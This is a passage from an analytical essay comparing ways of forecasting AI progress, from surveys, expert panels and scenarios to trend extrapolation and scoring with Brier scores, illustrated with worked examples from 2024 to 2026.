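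*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) later argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same outputs often show smooth improvement under a measure that gives partial credit. In the ten-step competition problem, for example, a moderate gain in accuracy per step produces a jump in the final score. This is encouraging for forecasters, because the partial-credit measure may reveal progress while the official score is still at zero. But a client who commissions an advertisement also uses all-or-nothing scoring, either accepting it or rejecting it, and smooth improvement in its components won't remove the jump in the acceptance rate.

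The average stays smooth because individual tasks jump from failure to success at different times. With 200 tasks, each jump adds only half a percentage point. Forecasters can then predict when the average will reach 60% without knowing which 120 tasks models will have solved by then.

Extending the trend lets a forecaster turn a ranking of projects by difficulty into dates. If models mostly master easier projects first, they should master a project that is harder than 90% of the others when their average score reaches about 90%. On the Remote Labor Index, the fitted curve reaches that level in September 2027 if its ceiling is 100%, and never reaches it if its ceiling is 80%. Models should master a project of medium difficulty around December 2026 with either ceiling. The trend does not show where the tree-care advertisement ranks in difficulty.

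## How the methods compare on the same questions

To compare the three methods fairly, researchers would have to randomly split a few hundred people into three equal groups, have one go by feel, one extend a trend and one reason from how developers train models, and then score everyone on the same questions. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from surveys in which some forecasters explained their reasoning, and from older predictions whose dates have arrived or are getting close. These forecasters chose their own methods, so those who used different methods may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about AI.

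### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people predicted several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores.

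| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improving machine-learning code, with no fixed right answer | 0.60, then 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems | 55.0%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
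| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code a model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.

Errors in percentage points are hard to compare because a point is harder to gain near 100%. In odds, the Cybench result was 2.8 times the forecast (4.6 passes per failure instead of 1.6). Forecasters underestimated the odds by a factor of 1.8 on OSWorld and overestimated them by a factor of 1.7 on SWE-Bench Verified. Those two errors are about equally large in odds, although the OSWorld error is 12.6 points and the SWE-Bench Verified error is 7.1.

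The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors partly cancelled out in the combined median. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

Some participants also gave 80% credible intervals. These contained the answer 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench, which is respectable for forecasts made a year ahead. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later.

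### What the forecasters said they were doing

Only a few dozen people explained their benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI read the explanations and described patterns in them, but nobody sorted the explanations by a fixed rule. Some of the groups below may contain only a few people.

The clearest case of intuition is Cybench. Many of those who explained their forecasts said they expected the benchmark to be quite hard, rather than extending the existing trend. Epoch AI couldn't see how they got from that expectation to a number. The median was also low because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny. That belief would have produced a low forecast even from someone who judged the models correctly. On RE-Bench, people who forecast less than 0.9 also gave little reasoning, and some said only that their number was a naive guess.

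People who forecast high scores were more likely to argue from how models are trained. On SWE-Bench Verified, some said that coding tasks suit reasoning models especially well, and others that companies were optimising their models for this benchmark. A third group argued that scores saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers all of these arguments broadly right, but forecasters could not use them to tell whether the score would stop at 81% or 90%, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. Epoch AI later found that the models in its own tests had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecaster had expected one system to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

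The same thing happened on RE-Bench. People who forecast 1.2 or more tended to say that the tasks had fast feedback and that developers would optimise for them. Some forecast above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably because they hadn't considered a maximum. People who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement, and the result of 1.13 fell in that range. This is the best evidence in the survey for trend extrapolation, but it is weak. Different people extrapolated from different data and got different answers. The result also covers only five of the seven tasks, and comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested two other strong models.

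Mechanism arguments could also make people too cautious. On OSWorld, forecasters who gave low estimates said that using a computer takes visual skills, which language models tend to lack. But a model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen.

An argument from the difficulty of the problems failed on FrontierMath. An Epoch AI writer had thought a score of 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and models seemed likely to solve most of both. But difficulty for humans didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the hard part.

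### Revenue and risk ratings

The survey's largest miss was on revenue rather than benchmarks. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

About half of this error came from the starting point. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times from the old baseline, but revenue grew about 4.8 times from the newer one, to $30.4 billion. The outdated baseline therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36 and the underestimated growth by a factor of 1.4, which together account for the whole 1.9-fold gap. Many respondents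 said they were extending past growth, but the starting value was out of date and the growth rate rose, so this was largely a failure of trend extrapolation.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, a question with no data series to extrapolate. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every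 time.

The 30% forecast accounted for most of the error. A model could qualify as "high" either by inventing a truly novel threat or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training to create a known kind of threat. Epoch AI says that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition. Many forecasters focused on the first, which was harder, and argued that models would struggle to meet it. They may well have been right about that.

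### Resolved forecasts from a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that collect numerical forecasts and the reasons for them. If someone sorted the reasons by method and matched them to results, the surveys could eventually allow a proper comparison of methods. The organisers want to identify the most accurate forecasters, but the most detailed scoring so far seems to come from a panel member, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

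Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Most also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

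The panel was even further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. If both figures refer to the same problems, most superforecasters predicted a 2030 score less than seven points above what AI had already reached.

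Todd gives two reasons for these low forecasts, both about trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. Adding two points a year gives 8% two years later, while doubling the odds each year gives 14%.

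Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The LEAP white paper gives a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these famous open problems carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly from expecting that problems needing new insight would be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers.

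### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast of the language models of 2030 deliberately combines two methods. Steinhardt extended measured trends, then asked which kinds of work would suit a system built the way language models are. The forecast has more than three years left to run, but it can already be compared with the models of late 2026.

| Field | Forecast for 2030 | Late 2026 |
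|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| Coding | Superhuman | Very strong on contests and precisely specified projects, weaker on ordinary professional work |
| Autonomy | Several days of human work before someone has to reset or steer the model | A 50% time horizon of about a working week, but a much shorter one at 80% |
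| Robotics | 40% chance that a general-purpose model can assemble a scale-model Ferrari | Open |

In mathematics, the forecast came true in substance about four years early. Steinhardt proposed giving a model and the mathematics faculty of a university in San Diego the same five theorems, picked at random from a combinatorics journal. Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that the 2030 model would solve more of them than the median professor, and faster. Nobody seems to have run this test, but it would be strange to wait for it before accepting that the forecast came true.

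The coding forecast is harder to grade because "superhuman" could mean several things. A model that beats nearly every human in a programming contest is superhuman in one sense. But the code in Greenblatt's large software projects was poor, and no model that Hong tried met Epoch AI's standard for employees. So progress is ahead of the forecast on coding tasks with a clear test, and the forecast is still undecided for the rest.

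The autonomy forecast also doesn't specify a success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR's measurements suggest that models could do tasks that take people several days in 2026, four years earlier than forecast. But Steinhardt was thinking about whether people could rely on a model without checking on it, and a model that fails half the time needs a lot of checking. Steinhardt called the forecast a "(very rough) guess".

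The reasons behind the forecast have held up better than its dates. Steinhardt argued that AI would most affect work that suits its strengths, needs no slow experiments, and either splits into reliable pieces or has an automatic measure of success. Mathematics meets all three conditions. Machine-learning research meets them partly, and Steinhardt expected people to keep choosing the direction and judging the results. METR's November update fits that expectation, since no model designed an evaluation that METR's staff could use. Steinhardt ranked physical work last because data about the physical world are expensive to collect and evolution has made people good at physical tasks.

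### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that describes the coming years one at a time. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him to see how accurate it had been.

The main success of Kokotajlo's essay was predicting the order in which developers would build chatbots, chain-of-thought reasoning and agents. Kokotajlo reasoned that once a model predicts text well, the obvious next step is to train it to hold a conversation. Developers would then let it write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, and later combine several models that call on each other and check each other's work. The essay's timing was also good, but Kokotajlo credits luck for getting the exact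 years right. Kokotajlo forecast the growth in model size by extending trends from earlier work, including Cotra's.

The essay was less accurate about how developers would build agents. It predicted that they would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. Games are easy to score, so verifier's law would have supported this prediction. Companies instead built training environments from mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, and now thinks a rough calculation would have exposed the problem. Processing a game's images in real time is very expensive, and few customers would pay more for it. Developers can therefore take a long time to train models on a task that is easy to practise, if nobody has a reason to pay for the training.

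Kokotajlo's forecasts were least accurate where they depended on institutions. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and new factories ran late. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the essay. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which hasn't happened.

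The second scenario, AI 2027, came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues described how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, and gave numbers for many of the steps. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. On the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so 12 months of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. A later note on the same page raised the figure to 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

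These grades depend a lot on how they are averaged. In the first round, the mean grade across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 65%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. The later round dropped some of the oldest predictions, so part of the change between rounds may not reflect faster progress. The forecasters also graded their own work, though they published the individual results.

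The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Some of its other errors were political or commercial. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but in 2025 the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. It also had China combining its AI projects by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of this.

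In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They say this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before the estimate, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. METR's estimate has a wide range, so forecasts that moved this far because of it could move back.

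### A good mechanism with one bad number

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report shows how much one wrong number can distort a forecast. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when developers would have that much. For the first estimate, Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain and the total computation in evolution. For the second, Cotra estimated how quickly spending would grow, chips would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result.

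Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's Bio Anchors report with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with coming fairly close on spending and chip prices. But the report's central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real rate was about 200%.

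The 30% came mainly from a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match an old result had halved every 16 months, a 68% improvement in efficiency each year. Cotra lowered that figure, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the task in the image study was easy. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

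A simplified calculation shows why this number mattered so much. Suppose that developers had to increase effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, by a factor of 10^12 from its 2020 level. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀ g

| Assumption | Growth per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimates | 3.6 times | 22 years |
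| The same, with the image study's 68% | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| The same, with the actual 200% | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| All parameters corrected | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Correcting only the estimate for algorithms removes more than eight of the ten years of error. A tenfold error in the guess about the brain would have moved the date by less than two years. Critics spent a lot of effort on the stranger biological guesses, which hardly affected the result. Cotra's full model was more detailed and gave later dates, but a similar correction works there. When John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

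Nobody can confirm the corrected date yet, and the bad parameter is easier to find in hindsight. But a forecaster could have run this check in 2020 by varying each input across its plausible range and seeing how far the date moved. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, yet the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain rates, such as algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers.

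### Order, date and size of error

These records modestly support reasoning from mechanism as a way to predict the order in which capabilities arrive. Steinhardt and Kokotajlo both reasoned from how the technology works, and both got an important sequence largely right years ahead. But people remember these two forecasts partly because they turned out well, and nobody asked a comparison group for an intuitive ranking at the time. The OSWorld forecasters also reasoned from what models find hard, and that reasoning misled them.

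Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait makes short-range and long-range forecasts of dates comparable. A ratio above 1 means the capability arrived sooner than forecast.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 29 years | Under 2 years | About 16 |
| Metaculus crowd, 2023: gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | About 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 |
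| Steinhardt, 2023: AI beats most mathematicians at proving theorems | Up to 7 years | Just over 3 years | About 2 |
| AI 2027: average of its measured predictions | 1 year | 1.1 to 1.4 years | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| AI company leaders, by Todd's rule of thumb | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 0.3 to 1 |

Three of these five rows concern mathematics, where progress was unusually fast, so the high ratios are due as much to the subject as to the forecasters. The forecasts also come from different years, and later forecasters had seen more of the acceleration. But the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had also seen much of it and still had the worst ratio. How they arrived at their forecast of 2054 is unknown.

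Forecasts tied to a measured series made smaller errors. In 2025, Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, which would bring it to two weeks around the start of 2028. If it was one working week in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks around March 2027, about ten months earlier than Greenblatt expected. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the horizon was also too low. Both errors came mostly from a change in the pace of doubling. A forecaster can look for such a change and correct the forecast within months.

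Forecasts of AI can be too high as well as too low. *2025 in AI predictions* collected predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI, though it warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be optimists. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best model scored about 37%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but AI solved one nine months after the deadline, so this forecast was far closer to the actual date than the median researcher's.

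## A complete forecast, from ranking to scoring

In January 2026, Cotra published ten forecasts on Planned Obsolescence about particular tasks, alongside the forecasts of time horizons and ECI scores. In each of five fields, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do an easier task by 31 December 2026, and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. These ten forecasts suit a worked example because each has a probability and a deadline, and Cotra checked on all of them in August.

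| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game that was about to come out |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film with at least two characters | Make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra couldn't easily tell from those shown at festivals |
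| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) as good as the worst ones that sell | Make a text adventure or visual novel that matches or beats a well-regarded existing one |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish |

Cotra also set conditions. For films and games, the AI gets a one-paragraph prompt. When playing games, it has to use a generic scaffold and can have no special training on the game. If the budget matters, the AI may spend about what a person would charge for the same job.

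Cotra gave every easier task the same 80%, so the forecast ranked the tasks within each field but not the fields themselves. Someone forecasting from how models are trained could try to rank the fields too.

### Ranking the five fields

The table ranks the fields on training data, prerequisites, how someone could check a result, and how easily a model could try again.

| Rank and field | Training data | Prerequisites in January | Checking | Trying again |
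|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematics | Many proofs and solved problems | Gold-medal results at the 2025 Olympiad | A program can check a formal proof | Thousands of cheap attempts |
| 2. Game design | Plenty of code and fiction | Good at code, weaker at long stories | A program can test whether a game runs, but not whether it is fun | Cheap to run and revise |
| 3. Game play | Many guides to old games, few to new ones | Weak at reading screens and remembering earlier play | The game shows who won | Easy to restart, but a game can take hours |
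| 4. Video | Huge amounts of film | Good at short clips, weaker at keeping a story coherent | A person or model has to watch | Each new version costs money |
| 5. Logistics | Few complete records of anyone planning an event | Able to write emails and search the web, but not reliably enough | Only the event shows whether the plan worked | Guests reply slowly, and some mistakes are final |

Mathematics does well in every column and logistics does badly in nearly all of them, so their ranks are fairly secure. The order of the other three depends on how the forecaster weights the columns. Someone who cared most about data could put video second.

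This ranking was easy to get right because it dates from December 2026, when most of the results were already known. Someone ranking the fields in January might have put game play last, because language models were poor at reading screens. The table shows how to rank fields but is not evidence that ranking them this way works.

The opportunity to practise also depends on the terms of the question. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) used RL to train networks on Slay the Spire 2 itself. With some search during the hardest fights, the networks won 68% to 80% of runs at the highest difficulty, depending on the character. Human players of all levels win 11% to 20% of the runs they upload at that difficulty. But each network practised on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. A run takes about 800 decisions with one of the characters, so if a run takes a person an hour, 50 hours of play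 is about 40,000 decisions. Even the network with the least practice had over 30,000 times as much. Cotra's conditions rule out this much practice, because the AI may spend only about as much time learning the game as a person would.

### What had happened by August, and since

In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave Cotra's verdicts on all ten tasks.

| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
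| Game play | Done | Not done |
| Logistics | Unclear | Far from done |
| Video | Not done, but on track | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after months of play, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper.

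Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help look for evidence. Fable answered that an AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone publicising it, while Sol answered that this probably hadn't happened yet. The best long films they found were simple scenes, such as fish swimming. They also found visual novels on sale advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but Cotra suspected that most had needed more human work than writing one paragraph.

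Overall, Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of the forecasts, game play and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. This fits the ranking, but the comparison would be weak even without hindsight. A field could be "ahead" because Cotra had set its thresholds too low. Pokémon also came earlier in the calendar than the Olympiad, because nobody could attempt the 2026 problems until July.

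Since August, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That leaves little doubt about the mathematics, but an AI may or may not be able to write the paper. On game play, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the base difficulty of the original Slay the Spire. It won 35% at the highest difficulty of the sequel, where top players win an estimated 95%.

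GPT-6 Astra also finished the dungeon game NetHack in September, on its third attempt, using a scaffold it had written. This seems to be the first time a language-model agent has finished the game (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). But the agent could consult outside information, including the game's source code, so the win is weak evidence that a model could master an unfamiliar game through practice.

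### Turning the ranking into dates

Cotra's forecast of general progress was very good. Mantell and Stewart put the top ECI score at 169 in October, Cotra's median for the end of the year. But progress was much faster than Cotra had expected in mathematics and not in logistics, so even an accurate general trend needs adjusting for the type of task.

One way to adjust it is to multiply the general time horizon by a task-type factor. If the general horizon is T, the factor is f and the doubling time is d, AI should reach a 50% success rate on tasks of length L after a wait of

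d × log₂(L / (f × T))

Greenblatt had estimated a factor like this for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt had expected horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. In early 2026, they seemed to be about 20 times as long, and well over 100 times was plausible. If 20 is right, the estimate was too low by a factor of 5, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings. At the doubling time of roughly 3.5 months that Greenblatt gives for 2025, that is an error of about eight months.

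The table applies this to an easily checked software project that would take a person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. It starts from the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Task-type factor | Wait from February 2026 | Date of 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 months | September 2027 |
| 20 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 100 | 3 months | May 2026 |

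The general trend is the same in all three rows, so the guess about the factor accounts for the whole 16-month difference.

Guessing the factor brings intuition back into the forecast, even though the forecast uses a formula. If planning a birthday party takes a parent ten hours, then with a factor of 1, AI should have managed about half of such parties by February, but in August Cotra still couldn't tell whether it had managed any. One forecaster might choose a factor of 1/4 for logistics and another 1/40. Their dates would differ by 3.3 doublings, or nearly a year, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

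The factor can also change over time. Greenblatt thinks horizons on easily checked tasks are growing faster than exponentially, because an agent that can find and fix its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. If so, a factor of 20 in March would be too low by December.

### Measuring the factor

To measure the factor, researchers could draw a random sample of tasks of the relevant type before anyone knows which ones AI can do. They would time skilled people on this sample and on a general set of tasks, then run the same models on both with the same scaffold and budget. The factor is the 50% horizon on the sample divided by the 50% horizon on the general set.

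For party planning, the researchers could hire people to play the guests and suppliers. One guest might reply late and mention an allergy, and the bakery might cancel two days before the party. Judges would decide whether each plan would have worked, without knowing whether a person or an AI had made it. Varying the number of guests and the complications would produce tasks of different lengths.

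The human times have to be comparable. Kwa notes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR timed. Using the same convention for both sets would mostly cancel this error, because the error would affect both horizons in the same way. Kwa also points out that METR's tasks are better defined and need less background knowledge than much real work. Researchers could therefore vary one of these features at a time to see which changes the factor.

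The forecaster should also repeat the measurement on a later model. Suppose the general horizon is 10 hours and the horizon on the special tasks is 40 hours, a factor of 4. Six months later, the two horizons are 40 and 320 hours, a factor of 8. The general horizon has doubled every three months and the horizon on the special tasks every two, so the forecaster should extend the trend on the special tasks instead of multiplying the general horizon by 4.

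Even a crude measurement can show that a guess was bad. In March, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published Cotra's impression that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. That is at least 8 times METR's 12-hour estimate, twice the factor Greenblatt had expected. But Cotra was judging from a few impressive projects, and a random sample might have given a lower figure.

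### Giving weights to several methods

Forecasters who don't trust any single method can combine several. The AI Futures Project did this in mid-2026 when it forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

The group had relied on time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or how much the trend would speed up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted that changing one parameter, which controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It suggested that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift) could give much narrower ranges.

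The AI Futures Project therefore added two methods, one based on coding uplift and one on AI company revenue. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, so the simple version of the uplift method extends the growth of uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of about 21 months, until about spring 2028. The table keeps the same doubling time and required uplift and changes only the current uplift.

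| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees | 13 months |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo arrived at 2 by judging how far to trust each source.

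The five-month doubling time is partly a judgement too. In surveys seven months apart, Anthropic employees reported uplifts of 1.25 and then 4, which implies a doubling about every two months. The first figure was the median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Allowing for the later model's unusual strength raised the estimate to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five partly out of respect for two other researchers who felt the pace was slower.

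For the revenue method, the group used the finding that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. It then had to guess what the leading company's revenue would be when an Automated Coder arrived.

Each forecaster weighted the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift because its threshold was clearest. The combined probability of reaching the milestone by a given date is the weighted average of the three methods' probabilities. For example, suppose a forecaster gives uplift a weight of 50%, time horizon 30% and revenue 20%. If the methods' probabilities of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 are 60%, 40% and 50%, the combined probability is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 50%, or 52%.

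Averaging the methods' probabilities is safer than averaging their dates. If one method points to 2028 and another to 2040, the average date is 2034, which neither method supports. A weighted average of the probabilities keeps both 2028 and 2040 as possibilities.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share a model. They differ in how they estimate the computing power and better algorithms an Automated Coder would need, but the same model projects when developers will have them. If that projection is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The group also acknowledged that it might have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing parameters for that method.

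The forecasters then adjusted the combined result by hand. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. These adjustments are based on intuition, but readers can see their size and, once the outcome is known, compare the forecasts with and without them.

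### Scoring the forecasts

Cotra expected about four of the five easier tasks to come true. If they do, each of the four successes adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the total, and the failure adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The Brier score is their average:

(4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16

A score of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% every time. It is also the average score for 80% forecasts that come true 80% of the time.

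A good ranking of the fields could have improved the score, but a confident wrong one could have made it worse. Suppose a forecaster had given the easier tasks probabilities of 95% in mathematics, 85% in both game play and game design, 75% in video and 60% in logistics, which still average 80%. If only the logistics task failed, these forecasts would score about 0.09 instead of 0.16. If only the mathematics task failed, they would score about 0.23.

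Cotra's score across all ten forecasts is 0.04 plus 0.06 for each one that turns out wrong. Four are still open to dispute: the party, the short film, the visual novel and the mathematics paper. If the other six stay as they were in August, they will all match what Cotra expected. A judge who then accepted the party, the film and the visual novel but rejected the paper would give Cotra a nearly perfect 0.04. A judge who made the opposite four rulings would give 0.28, which is worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The score therefore depends more on how strictly the judge reads the questions than on any improvement Cotra could have made to the probabilities.

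### Why ten related forecasts say little

Even if nobody disputed the results, ten forecasts would be a small sample. Suppose a forecaster's "80%" predictions come true only 60% of the time. If the results are independent, the forecaster still has a 34% chance of getting at least four out of five right, and a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

The ten results aren't independent, because a better general model would help with nearly all the tasks. If the correlation between every pair of results is ρ, the success rate on five tasks is about as informative as the success rate on 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.4, that is about two independent tasks.

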